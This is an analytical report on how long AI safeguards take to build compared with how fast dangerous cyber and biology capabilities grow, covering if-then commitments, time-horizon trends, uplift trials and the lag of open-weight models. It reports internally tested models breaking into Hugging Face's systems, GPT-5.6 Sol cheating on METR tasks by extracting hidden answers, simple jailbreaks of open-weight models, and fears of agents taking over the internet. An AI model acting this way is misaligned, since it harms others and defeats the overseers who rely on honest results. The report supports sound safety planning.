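# Lead times for AI safeguards and the speed at which dangerous capabilities appear

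## Safeguards, capability triggers and the timing problem

A developer might train an AI model and then find in testing that it can coach an amateur through making a biological weapon. Foreign intelligence services would then have a reason to steal the model, and keeping it from them would take a specially built secure facility. If the developer did not already have one, building it would take years.

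The case is hypothetical, but the building time is realistic. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a draft standard for defending AI systems against the most capable states, lists facilities, hardware and staff capability among the things a developer must plan years ahead. According to RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026), data centres that only run finished models are a partial exception. Engineers could already build them with proven technology, provided the operators accept limited connectivity, fixed software and restricted physical access, though the centres would still need detailed design and prototypes.

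A safeguard is a technical or organisational protection against theft, misuse or misbehaviour of an AI model. Its lead time is the time from the decision to build it until it works and has passed its tests. Since 2023, AI companies have mostly tied safeguards to capabilities, so that once a model can do a certain dangerous thing, a certain safeguard must be in place. This works only if the safeguard can be ready when the capability appears. That depends on how long the safeguard takes to build, how fast the capability appears, and which event obliges the developer to start.

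### The stages of a model's life

The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the science guided by more than 100 experts, divides model development into six stages, from data collection to updates after release. For questions of timing, it helps to divide the process slightly differently, starting with planning and making internal use a separate stage.

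| Stage | What the developer does | Risk that begins here |
|---|---|---|
| Planning | Chooses the size of the model, gathers and filters data, secures computing power | None from the model, which does not exist yet |
| Pre-training | Feeds the model vast amounts of text, images or audio, for weeks or months, on tens or hundreds of thousands of chips | Theft of the model |
| Post-training | Refines the model for particular uses, often by rewarding good answers, and tests it between rounds | Harmful actions by the model during training or tests |
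| Internal use | Lets staff, and other software inside the company, work with the model | Misuse by insiders; sabotage by a model with unintended goals |
| Release | Gives customers access online, or publishes the model for download | Misuse by outsiders |
| Later upgrades | Adds tools, better prompting and further training | Dangerous abilities that the model lacked when the developer tested it for release |

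Planning a model carries no risk of its own, but some safeguards are harder to add after that stage. Developers can filter dangerous material out of the training data, for example, and Bengio and colleagues cite research in which this kept models from learning about biological threats. A developer who decides to do this only after pre-training has to train the model again or try to make it unlearn the material, and current unlearning methods are unreliable.

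Safety testing has tended to focus on the period just before release. METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) traces this habit to ordinary products such as cars and toys, which mainly endanger the customer, so a test before sale catches most of the danger. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, thinks the better comparison is with dangerous pathogens and nuclear technology, for which society demands strict security long before deployment. A powerful model can harm the public while it is still inside the company, because thieves may copy it, employees may misuse it for their own purposes, or it may pursue goals that nobody gave it.

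These dangers also differ in how easily a developer can stop them. Taking a model offline stops misuse by customers, and ending internal use stops misuse by staff. Ending a training run does not remove the danger of theft, because the model weights, the learned numbers that make up the model, are still in storage. Deleting the weights would remove that danger, unless someone had already copied them. Bengio and colleagues note that some companies' policies provide for deletion, while others provide only for a pause.

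Events in 2026 have strengthened METR's case. In July OpenAI (2026) disclosed that models it was testing internally, including a research prototype it never meant to release, had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Marius Hobbhahn, head of the testing organisation Apollo Research, concluded in Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) that "external deployment is just no longer the important barrier for harm." Unreleased models have also become more capable. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, reports that Anthropic and OpenAI both hold models far more powerful than those they sell. Her sources are anonymous, but Bengio and colleagues had already described the same gap, and Anthropic's spokesperson told her that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe."

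### Three kinds of safeguard

Weight security covers the measures that stop an outsider or a disloyal employee from copying the weights, such as isolated networks, tight limits on access, vetted staff and tamper-resistant hardware. It comes first because whoever has the weights can run the model without any of the developer's other protections. The research institute RAND grades it on Security Levels from SL1, which protects against amateurs, to SL5, which is meant to protect against the most capable states. Weight security has to work as soon as there are weights worth stealing, which can be well before pre-training ends.

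A misuse classifier is a separate model that reads users' requests and the main model's answers and blocks the harmful ones. The hardest attack for it to stop is a universal jailbreak, which reliably defeats a model's protections across a class of harmful requests. Bengio and colleagues rate such filters as very effective against misuse, though they use extra computing power and some attacks still get through. A classifier usually has to be ready by release, when outsiders first gain access to the model. It can't stop misuse by someone who steals the model's weights, because they can run the model without it.

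Incident response with threat intelligence is the least visible of the three. It consists of the people and procedures needed to detect a theft or misuse in progress, contain it and repair the damage, along with knowledge of who is likely to attack and how. A company cannot build all of this alone, so part of the lead time depends on governments. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo wants US intelligence agencies to collect and share information on state threats to AI systems, which would require faster security clearances for key people in the industry.

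### If-then commitments

An if-then commitment is a promise that ties a safeguard to a capability. Karnofsky (2024) gives its form in *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction*: "If an AI model has capability X, risk mitigations Y must be in place." The developer also promises that if the mitigations are not ready in time, it will delay release, or development itself, until they are.

Karnofsky works through one example. The "if" is what he calls a tripwire and most policies call a capability threshold, the level of ability at which a model needs stronger safeguards. His tripwire is the ability to advise a malicious person well enough to give them a substantial chance, say above 10 percent, of producing and releasing a catastrophic chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. He pictures someone with a college education but no deep expertise, and perhaps $50,000 and six months to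 spend. The "then" is that the developer may offer the model only in ways that reliably defeat a determined person's attempts to extract such advice, and may store it only where a terrorist group would be highly unlikely to get the weights. A developer that cannot meet these conditions should not release the model, or even keep it.

The scheme is attractive because people can agree on it while disagreeing about how close the danger is. Those who expect AI to reach the tripwire soon also expect the safeguards soon. People who think this will happen late or never can still agree, because they expect the scheme to require little more than a programme of tests.

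Karnofsky accounts for the time that safeguards take. He includes a buffer, so the "then" part begins when tests suggest a model is nearing the tripwire. He expects companies to forecast when the dangerous capability will arrive and to staff their security and misuse teams to finish by that date. He also thinks the ban on keeping an unprotected model probably requires a pause in development once warning signs appear. A company that adopts the if-then form without the forecasting and the buffer leaves out the harder parts of his proposal.

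The idea dates from 2023, when Karnofsky helped METR develop it under the name "responsible scaling policies"; he credits the term "if-then commitments" to another paper. He also discloses that he is married to Anthropic's president and has a financial interest in both Anthropic and OpenAI through her. Anthropic published the first such policy in September 2023, and OpenAI followed in December. Google DeepMind had done the same by the time Karnofsky wrote, and at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen developers promised to publish their own frameworks.

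Bengio and colleagues list twelve companies that have done so: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Amazon, Microsoft, NVIDIA, Cohere, xAI, Magic, Naver and G42. Their frameworks differ. Meta's, in the version Bengio and colleagues describe, rules out release at one level of risk and stops development at the next. Anthropic's, which the company has since changed, set a deployment standard and a security standard for each level. NVIDIA's higher tiers mainly determine how detailed the risk assessment must be and who must approve it. But the frameworks share a core requirement, described in METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, that developers must strengthen weight security and protection against misuse as a model approaches a capability threshold.

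Frameworks are often vague about what the developer must do at that point. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored twelve frameworks against 65 criteria drawn from the practice of industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They found that companies tend to promise to develop safeguards and seldom specify them in advance. A company that promises to develop a classifier at the threshold can wait to start until the model is already dangerous, whereas it would have to start early if it had promised to have a tested one by then. The study assessed written commitments, and a company may well prepare more than its framework requires, but outsiders have little means of knowing.

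### When the obligation begins

The trigger is the event or measurement that starts an obligation. Whoever writes the rule can place it early or late, such as at the start of a large training run, at an early warning in a test, or at confirmation, when testing shows that a model has reached a capability threshold. Warning time is the period between the trigger and the point when the dangerous capability exists.

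If a rule requires safeguards only after tests confirm a dangerous capability, the developer gets no warning time. Tests can only confirm a capability that a model already has, so by then the weights exist and staff may already be working with the model. The developer must then either run the risk or hold the model back for the full lead time of every missing safeguard. That may be tolerable for a safeguard that takes a few weeks, but a secure facility takes years.

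Bengio and colleagues report that several developers applied stronger safeguards in 2025 because they could not rule out that a new model had crossed a threshold. This is a sensible way to handle doubtful test results, but it works only if the developer already has the stronger safeguards.

Karnofsky's provision for delay closes part of the gap, because a company can hold back a release until its classifiers work. But holding back a release doesn't protect weights that already exist, so a delay meant to prevent theft has to come before the dangerous model is trained. Anthropic made such a delay in late 2026, when it moved the start of pre-training from November to January, partly to "improve the security guarding its model weights" (Rojas, 2026, *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*). The delay was at least six weeks, which is enough to strengthen existing defences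 but not to construct a new building. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has called for blocking the training or deployment of any developer's models that reach certain thresholds without matching improvements in safety and security (Ortutay, 2026, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*).

Despite these reasons to start early, there is a serious case against it. A developer that builds safeguards before the capability exists is relying on a forecast, and may prepare for the wrong threat. Policymakers face a similar problem, which Bengio and colleagues call the "evidence dilemma": waiting for conclusive evidence can leave society exposed, but acting on thin evidence can entrench measures that are ineffective or even harmful. They give an example of how quickly a reasonable rule can become outdated. Several governance schemes attach duties to the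 computing power used to train a model. Developers then learned to make a trained model more capable by giving it more computing power while it answers, which a limit on training does not capture.

Karnofsky grants much of this. He warned that many of the tests and mitigations of 2024 could look ill-conceived after another year or two of learning, and that the most important risks may be ones nobody has thought of. Money and engineers committed to the wrong safeguard are unavailable for the right one. The sums can be very large, and Nevo puts the cost of full-scale SL5 data centres at tens of billions of dollars. A company that spends heavily on protection may also lose ground to competitors that do not, and if those competitors are less careful, the public may be no safer.

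The objection is stronger for some safeguards than for others. Karnofsky replies that preparation does not need perfect foresight, because many different threats call for the same protections, above all strong security for model weights. Nevo would further limit the upfront commitment by developing the tools and designs now and leaving open whether to deploy them. Neither reply works as well for a misuse classifier, because its builders have to decide in advance which requests count as harmful.

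## How fast dangerous capabilities rise

Whether a safeguard is ready in time depends partly on how quickly dangerous capabilities grow. Researchers have measured that growth most closely for cyberattacks, where they can test whether a model breaks into the target system. In biology, the evidence consists mostly of comparisons with human experts, which show when models passed a certain level but don't give a steady rate of growth.

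### Measuring a time horizon

The usual measure is the time horizon, which is the length of task a model can complete at a stated success rate, based on how long the task takes a human expert. METR developed the method for software work, and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, adapted it to hacking. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* describes the procedure.

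AISI tests models on a collection of self-contained exercises. Each requires the model to find and exploit a weakness in a target system, using skills such as reverse engineering, which means working out how a program functions without its original code. An exercise's length is the time a cyber expert would need to complete it. AISI timed experts on more than a third of the exercises and relied on expert estimates for the rest. It then uses a model's successes and failures on all the exercises to calculate the exercise length at which the model would succeed 80 percent of the time. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic released in 2025, that length was 16 minutes.

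AISI also limits the model to 2.5 million tokens per exercise. Tokens are the word fragments a language model reads and writes, so the cap restricts how long the model can reason and try things out. This keeps old and new models comparable, but the results understate what the newest ones can do.

AISI estimates the growth rate by fitting an exponential curve to the horizons of the best models at each date. The curve is H(t) = H₀ × 2^(t/d), where H₀ is the horizon at the start, t is the number of months since the start and d is the doubling time in months. Modest changes in d make a large difference. The horizon grows 2.8-fold in a year if the doubling time is 8 months, and almost sixfold if it is 4.7 months.

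### Doubling times in cyber and software

In November 2025, AISI estimated a doubling time of 8 months. By February 2026 it had lowered the estimate to 4.7 months, counting from late 2024, when developers began to release reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering. In April, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 beat both trends by a wide margin. AISI could not tell whether they were an isolated jump or the start of a faster trend.

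Other measurements give a similar pace. Lyptus Research, a safety research firm, used METR's method in a separate study with ten professional security experts. According to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*, the firm also found that growth had sped up since 2024. AISI calculated a doubling time for software tasks in general from METR's results.

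| Estimate | Tasks | Doubling time | Growth in a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, November 2025 | Cyber | 8 months | 2.8-fold |
| AISI, February 2026 | Cyber, since late 2024 | 4.7 months | 5.9-fold |
| Lyptus Research, in The Decoder | Cyber, since 2019 | 9.8 months | 2.3-fold |
| Lyptus Research, in The Decoder | Cyber, since 2024 | 5.7 months | 4.3-fold |
| METR's results, calculated by AISI | Software, since late 2024 | 4.2 months | 7.2-fold |

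AISI's cautions about its numbers apply most to the newest models. Only six of its exercises take an expert eight hours or more, and it has few human timings for those six. Mythos Preview solved all six every time. GPT-5.5 did the same on five, and on the sixth once AISI lifted the token cap. Because these are the hardest exercises in the test, the results give only a lower bound on what the two models can do. The exercises also cover only some of the skills that a real attack needs, and AISI's larger simulations use small, undefended networks. The rate before Mythos Preview is more reliable, since it stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months when any single model was left out.

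Even the 4.7-month doubling time depends on the token cap. AISI's *More compute, more capability* repeated the analysis with 50 million tokens per exercise, and the best models' horizon rose from roughly 2 hours to 14. The trend for models from the preceding year was about 60 percent steeper, which shortens the doubling time by more than a third. Newer models make better use of extra tokens, so a low cap hides more of their ability. Attackers face no such cap, so the 4.7-month estimate probably understates how fast capabilities rise for those with money to spend.

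AISI's blog gives no cyber doubling time for the models of autumn 2026. METR's work on software suggests why such estimates have become harder to make. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, the model often cheated, for instance by extracting hidden source code that contained the expected answer. Its horizon at a 50 percent success rate was about 11 hours when METR counted cheating as failure, as it usually does, and more than 270 hours when cheating counted as success. METR considered neither number robust. Mythos Preview had reached at least 16 hours in an earlier evaluation, and The Decoder notes that only five of METR's 228 tasks were that long.

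METR has since added much longer and more open-ended tasks. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published the results in November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that some abilities were still growing exponentially, but that the models did worse where success depends on judgment. When asked to design new tests for AI models, they produced none that METR's staff found useful. Much of hacking belongs with the tasks whose results can be checked, because an exploit, a piece of code that takes advantage of a software flaw, either works or fails. Developers can train a model on such tasks by rewarding it whenever its answer is right.

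### Biology

Biology experiments take longer to check, and AISI has published no doubling time for biology. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers models up to October 2025, instead compares models with scientists. AISI wrote more than 280 open-ended biology questions on topics such as experiment design and laboratory technique. Experts with doctorates or similar experience scored 38 percent. Models first beat the experts at the beginning of 2024, and by 2025 the best models beat them by up to 60 percent.

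AISI also tested whether models could write protocols, the step-by-step instructions for laboratory work, because this is closer to running an experiment than answering questions is. Graders scored each protocol out of ten, and a score below five meant that something essential was missing. AISI then had some of the protocols tried in a laboratory. The first feasible protocols appeared in late 2024, less than a year after models had overtaken the experts at answering questions.

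Another study asked people without a scientific background to write protocols for viral recovery, a technique for producing virus in the laboratory. Some had help from an advanced model, while others had only the internet. The odds of writing a feasible protocol were 4.7 times higher in the group with AI (confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9). The probability of success rises by a smaller factor than the odds. If 20 percent of the internet group had succeeded, the AI group's success rate would be about 54 percent, with an interval from 41 to 66 percent. Even the low end would be a large effect, although the study measured written plans rather than virus produced.

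Troubleshooting may matter more to a novice, because experiments go wrong in ways that written instructions don't cover. AISI found the best models up to 90 percent better than human experts at giving troubleshooting advice. The models were weaker at completing a whole design. With tools, they could find the DNA sequences needed for a plasmid (a circular piece of DNA used in genetic engineering) but struggled to assemble them in the right order.

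These results are more than a year old, and the models have improved since. In October 2026 AISI published a test of whether coding agents can rebuild specialised biological AI tools from limited information, which would give users another route to the same abilities. To the extent that they can, restricting access to the tools protects less than it appears to.

### Gains without a new pre-training run

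A developer can end up with a more dangerous model without pre-training a new one. Bengio and colleagues report that improvements increasingly come from techniques applied after initial training, and the clearest examples are in cybersecurity.

AISI's cyber ranges are simulated networks in which a model has to carry out an entire attack after gaining a first foothold. One of them, "The Last Ones", has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. No model had completed the other, "Cooling Tower", until AISI received a later saved version of Mythos Preview. AISI reports that this version completed "Cooling Tower" in 3 of 10 attempts and "The Last Ones" in 6 of 10. A few weeks earlier, anyone relying on AISI's first round of tests would have concluded that no model could complete "Cooling Tower".

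The Chinese company Z.ai provides a cleaner comparison because it has published scores for two models built on the same base, GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, and GLM-5.3, released in August. Z.ai's model card *GLM-5.3* (2026) attributes every gain between them to post-training. On ExploitGym, a set of 869 tasks in building exploits, GLM-5.2 solved 39 within six hours and GLM-5.3 solved 130. On a second exploit test, ExploitBench, the score rose from 24.4 to 54.4. The score on CyberGym, which tests finding flaws, rose much less, from 77.2 to 84.5. The company had been aiming for better coding and longer tasks, and it writes that cyber capability "developed faster than we expected."

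People outside the developer can also make a model more capable by building scaffolds, software that lets the model use tools and break a task into parts. AISI found that in late 2024, the best scaffolds built by outsiders raised success on a software engineering test by almost 40 percent over a basic setup. The gap has since narrowed, perhaps because models now do more of the planning themselves or because the test has become too easy to show a difference.

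Using more tokens is simpler still, but for a long time it hardly helped, because models lost track of what they were doing or could not recover from mistakes. AISI and the security company Irregular found that this began to change in November 2025, and that recent models can productively use token budgets 10 to 50 times larger. The number of tokens a model needs grows roughly in line with the length of the task. AISI estimates that an agent needs thousands of tokens for a job that takes a person a minute, millions for an hour's work and billions for a week's work. No model AISI tested could finish "The Last Ones" with fewer than 30 million. Extra tokens do not help on every task. On a test of health questions, every model stopped improving within its usual budget.

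AISI tested filtering dangerous material out of training data as a safeguard for open-weight protein models, which anyone can download. The filtering worked, but its effect did not necessarily survive fine-tuning, a short round of extra training that anyone with the weights can do.

All of this shortens the warning a developer gets. A rule triggered by the start of pre-training would have given no new warning of GLM-5.3, because Z.ai used a base model it already had. Pre-release test results go out of date when the developer swaps in a stronger checkpoint or a customer builds a better scaffold. If the tester uses a small token budget, someone with a larger one may reach the dangerous capability before the tester does. Prices also tend to fall, so a criminal group may be able to afford a budget that only a state could have afforded a year earlier.

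### Smooth curves and sudden changes

What attackers can do can change abruptly even when a model's score rises steadily. Many attacks are chains of steps, and one failure can end the attempt. Suppose an attack has 32 steps, like "The Last Ones", and the model has the same probability of succeeding at each. At 90 percent per step, it completes the chain about 3 percent of the time. At 95 percent it does so 19 percent of the time, and at 98 percent more than half the time. Real attacks are less rigid, since a model can retry a failed step or find a way round it, but a modest gain in reliability could still make rare successes routine.

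Cost can produce the same effect. When the makers of a web browser fix a security flaw, they often publish the corrected code before users receive the update. Anyone who studies the correction can work out the flaw and attack people who don't have the update yet. This weakness, known as the "patch gap", is old. In *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) gave GLM-5.3 fixes that the makers of Firefox had published but not yet shipped. The model built working attacks on six recent versions of the browser, each for about $1,000 in computing power. A victim only had to open a web page for the attacker to read files and steal saved passwords. The makers of Firefox could not have used a trend line for exploit scores to predict the month in which their publishing routine would become dangerous.

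A large jump in a benchmark score may bring a smaller change in practice. Chauvin, Barry and colleagues (2026), of the research group Epoch AI, reviewed the public evidence on Mythos Preview. They found that its skill at building exploits was about seven months ahead of the trend, but could not establish how much better it was at discovering flaws in real software. Anthropic's Project Glasswing, which gave selected defenders access to the model, had produced a surge in reported vulnerabilities, but spending on the search had also surged.

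People disagree about how far ahead such changes can be predicted. The best argument for predictability is that the estimated growth rate has changed little under repeated checks. In a pseudonymous reanalysis, *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) allowed for errors in the human timings used to estimate METR's horizons. A plausible systematic error could raise or lower the horizons by a factor of 2.3, but the doubling time never shifted by more than 10 percent, because an error that multiplies every horizon by the same amount doesn't change how fast they double. The doubling time could still be wrong if METR's more skilled testers did the harder tasks, a possible bias that remains untested.

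Forecasts of this kind have also proved useful. Anthropic expected other developers to match Mythos Preview's exploit-building soon, which was one reason it limited access to the model and let defenders use it first. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) report in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that a rival model with this ability arrived within about five months.

But careful extrapolations have also been too low. Ajeya Cotra, a forecaster who now works at METR, predicted in January 2026 that the best software horizon would reach about 24 hours by the end of the year. The long-run trend implied somewhat less than 20 hours, but she raised her guess to allow for recent acceleration. By early March, METR had estimated about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, against 5 hours for the model Anthropic had released two and a half months earlier. In *I underestimated AI capabilities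 (again)*, Cotra (2026) concluded that her forecasts were already much too conservative, though she warned against taking the 12-hour estimate literally because its confidence interval ran from 5 to 66 hours. AISI also underestimated the pace of progress. It almost halved its estimate of the doubling time within three months, and two models then did better than the new estimate implied.

Time horizons are also an uneven measure of progress. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, recalculated METR's horizons without assuming that tasks become steadily harder for AI as they get longer for people. Between about 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks are hardly any harder for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier for a model than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold gains. Some rapid doubling may reflect models passing through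 this easier range. Fithian studied software tasks, so the pattern may not hold for AISI's cyber exercises, but Claude Sonnet 4.5's 16-minute horizon falls inside that range.

AI progress itself may also be speeding up. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), writes that AI has advanced "drastically faster" since about the summer of 2026, mainly because AI increasingly helps to build its successors. He worries that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of misbehaving agents could take over much of the internet. This forecast is a personal judgement, and he was arguing for a slowdown, but some outside evidence supports the acceleration. In *The Epoch Brief*, Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report that Claude Fable 5.2 scored above the earlier trend for reasoning models on Epoch AI's general index of capabilities, which combines many benchmarks. Newsroom America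 also mentions a heavily redacted METR study in which AI may have doubled the speed of AI progress at Anthropic.

On this evidence, planners can safely assume that cyber capability doubles within months rather than years, so they can't treat today's test results as valid for next year. They also can't use this evidence to schedule a safeguard for a particular quarter, and AISI says its results cannot show when AI will reach any given capability threshold.

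### The lag before open-weight models catch up

The developer of a closed model can monitor its use, block harmful requests and withdraw it if necessary, but loses that control once the weights are public. The developer's safeguards can therefore contain a dangerous ability only in the time between the first closed model with that ability and the first comparable open-weight one.

In cyber, open-weight models trail closed ones by about half a year. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry found in October 2026 that GLM-5.3, the best open-weight model on Epoch AI's cyber index, matched closed models from six to seven months earlier. Three months before that, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* had put the gap at four to seven months, down from six to ten for most of 2025. The four-month figure came from AISI's narrow exercises,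 on which GLM-5.2 matched Claude Opus 4.6, a model four months older. CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI models, also matched GLM-5.2 to Opus 4.6. On AISI's cyber ranges, GLM-5.2 only equalled Claude Opus 4.5, released almost seven months before it.

The choice of tests could explain the small differences between these estimates, so they do not establish that the gap is still closing. The estimates also do not apply to biology, which neither group measured. Across all capabilities, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives an average lag of four months for early 2026.

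A model that catches up on one ability can still trail on others. In Z.ai's own comparison, the best closed model solved 293 of the ExploitGym tasks within six hours, more than twice as many as GLM-5.3. But an attacker only needs a model that is good enough for the target, and open-weight models are cheap to run. AISI calculated that a full attempt at one of its cyber ranges cost about $85 with either Claude model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and just over $1 with the weaker DeepSeek V4-Pro.

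The safeguards on such models are easy to bypass. Fasano and colleagues used simple techniques to get past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64 to 100 percent of attempts, while the same techniques failed against Anthropic's protected models. They work for a competitor of GLM-5.3's developer, Z.ai, but AISI found similar weaknesses in earlier open-weight models. When DeepSeek V4-Pro refused a task, repeating the request a few times was usually enough to make it comply.

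Defenders can use the lag to prepare, and it starts when the closed model appears, whether or not they have access to it. Those in Project Glasswing did have access, and they found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software before attackers had anything comparable. Organisations outside such a programme have the same half-year, and even without the model they can install updates faster and fix known weaknesses. The cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries, urged roughly this in June 2026. Uren (2026) interprets their warning as an admission that governments can no longer keep powerful hacking abilities from hostile actors.

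Half a year is long enough to repair many individual flaws, but replacing old systems or changing how a software company ships its updates can take longer. Defenders also cannot count on having the full half year, because attackers who steal a closed model's weights get its abilities immediately, without waiting for an open-weight release.

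## Why confirmation of a dangerous capability comes late

A model can have a dangerous ability for months before its developer confirms it. Someone has to design a test, get the model to perform as well as it can and, for the most serious risks, observe people working with it. The developer then has to decide what the results mean. Newer models arrive in the meantime, so a finding may be about a model that is already out of date.

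### From ability to finding

Testers can't ethically have amateurs try to make a biological weapon with a model's help, so they use proxies, which are harmless tasks that require similar skills. The quickest proxies are benchmarks, fixed sets of questions or exercises that a developer can run in the days or weeks between finishing a model and releasing it. For years benchmarks were enough, because models did worse on them than biologists, and a developer could argue that such models offered little dangerous help.

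That argument failed in early 2025, when OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94 percent of expert virologists at troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, as Luca Righetti recalls in a piece for METR (2026). Epoch AI examined the biological tests of eight developers and found that models had quickly reached top scores on published benchmarks, including those meant to measure practical laboratory skill. But benchmarks leave out much of what makes real laboratory work hard, so a high score doesn't prove that a model is dangerous.

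Testers also have to draw out the model's best performance, and many people are bad at this. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026), novices had access to several leading models and up to 13 hours for the longest computer-based tasks, but they often scored lower than models working alone. Such scores depend on the users' skill as well as the model's ability, so they can rise as users improve, even if the model stays the same.

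In expert red-teaming, specialists question a model at length to see how much dangerous help they can get. Deloitte's biosecurity staff spent three days doing this with Claude Opus 4. Uplift trials compare people who have the model with people who don't. In one Anthropic trial, participants had two days to draft a plan for acquiring a bioweapon. Each group had only eight to ten people, but the Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025) listed no trials for the six other developers it covered.

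Larger trials need far more preparation. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) describes a study of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The organisers invited more than 7,000 people and checked each of the more than 2,000 registrants by hand. They ended up with 527 usable teams.

Outside review of the evidence can catch mistakes, but it adds further delay. METR (2026) published its assessment of one section of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) about ten weeks after the report came out.

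### The Claude Opus 4 decision

In 2025 Anthropic's policy set a capability threshold for models that could significantly help people with a basic scientific or technical education to obtain, produce or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. A model that crossed the threshold needed the protections of AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), which include tighter weight security and misuse classifiers. According to Anthropic, a model also needed these protections if the company had not yet determined that the model was far enough below the threshold.

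Claude Sonnet 3.7, released in February 2025, was far enough below the capability threshold not to need stronger protections. But it had improved on some weapons-related proxy tasks, and Anthropic expected later models to come close to the threshold. According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), the company then decided to give its next top model the stronger protections whether or not tests showed a need for them. It wanted the protections ready early and expected them to need several rounds of corrections.

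The next top model was Claude Opus 4, and its results were ambiguous. In the two-day planning trial, people using it without its safeguards scored 63 percent, compared with 25 percent for people with only the internet. This uplift of 2.53 times was below the threshold of 2.8 that Anthropic had set for the test. Every participant's plan still contained critical failures. Deloitte's experts found substantially more risk in parts of the process, along with errors that would stop many attackers. Some outside testers told Anthropic that the model's behavior was qualitatively different from that of any model they had tested.

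Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3 protections in May 2025 because it could not rule out that the model needed them. The company said it was still evaluating the model and might remove the protections if they proved unnecessary. It kept the smaller Claude Sonnet 4, which had an uplift of 1.70, under the ordinary protections.

Nine months later, Anthropic wrote in its *Risk Report* that it still had "significant uncertainty" about the danger from Opus 4 and its successors. It did not know how skilled an attacker would be, experts disagreed about how much hands-on knowledge matters, and its tests used proxies for the real tasks. By then it had also stopped trying to settle the question for each new model. It gave ASL-3 protections to any model with general capabilities similar to or greater than those of Opus 4, and saved its expensive uplift trials for weaker models that might not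 need those protections. For Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic's best model at the time, the report therefore gave the planning results from Opus 4.

Karnofsky, who led the rewriting of Anthropic's policy, described the same impasse in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026). He wrote that the company could no longer make a good enough case that the risk was low, but "we still lack compelling evidence that it is high either." The evidence was lacking despite what he called a well-resourced randomised controlled trial, whose results were "forthcoming". He did not name the trial, but the most likely candidate is one by Active Site, a research nonprofit, which had posted its results six days earlier.

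### Eight weeks in a laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the Active Site trial of 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. In the summer of 2025, the participants worked alone in a real laboratory for up to 39 four-hour sessions. Seventy-seven of them, chosen at random, had the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without safety classifiers. The other 76 had only the internet. Neither group received instructions for the experiments, and participants had to work out which materials to request.

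The main measure was how many people completed all three tasks that model making a virus from its genetic sequence. They had to keep human cells alive over several generations, assemble pieces of DNA, and produce a virus that cannot replicate on its own. Four people in the AI group (5.2 percent) and five in the internet group (6.6 percent) completed all three, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

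The details are more favourable to AI. In the cell task, 69 percent of the AI group succeeded, against 55 percent of the internet group, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. The AI group was also ahead at 21 of 22 intermediate steps. It did slightly worse at completing the DNA assembly, where the models often suggested the wrong sequences and reagents. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource.

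So few people finished all three tasks that the trial could have missed a real effect. Hong and colleagues planned the trial assuming success rates of about 19 percent with the internet and 40 percent with AI. At the rates they saw, the trial had a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success and a 73 percent chance of detecting a tripling. Pooling all the tasks, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. The trial is therefore good evidence against a very large effect in mid-2025, but it does not rule out a moderate one.

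The study may also understate what a determined person could do, since 40 percent of the AI group never uploaded an image for a model to examine. On the other hand, the organisers supplied the building, equipment and materials that a real attacker would have to find.

Righetti, who helped run the trial, reports that it took four people more than a year and cost $1.9 million. Four new frontier models came out while it was under way. The results appeared in February 2026, six months after the last session. By then Anthropic was selling Opus 4.6. Righetti thinks an experienced team could work faster, and proposes running such trials about every six months alongside ordinary benchmarks. Developers would keep releasing models between trials and tighten safeguards if a trial found a problem. As he notes, this assumes a release can be reversed, so it can't work for a model whose weights anyone can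 download.

Computer-based studies have found much larger effects. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as novices without it (95 percent confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87), and they beat experts on three of the four benchmarks that allowed a comparison. But accurate answers on a computer may not help someone solve practical laboratory problems, such as cells that keep dying. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, a review from September 2026, still described the evidence on laboratory tasks as mixed.

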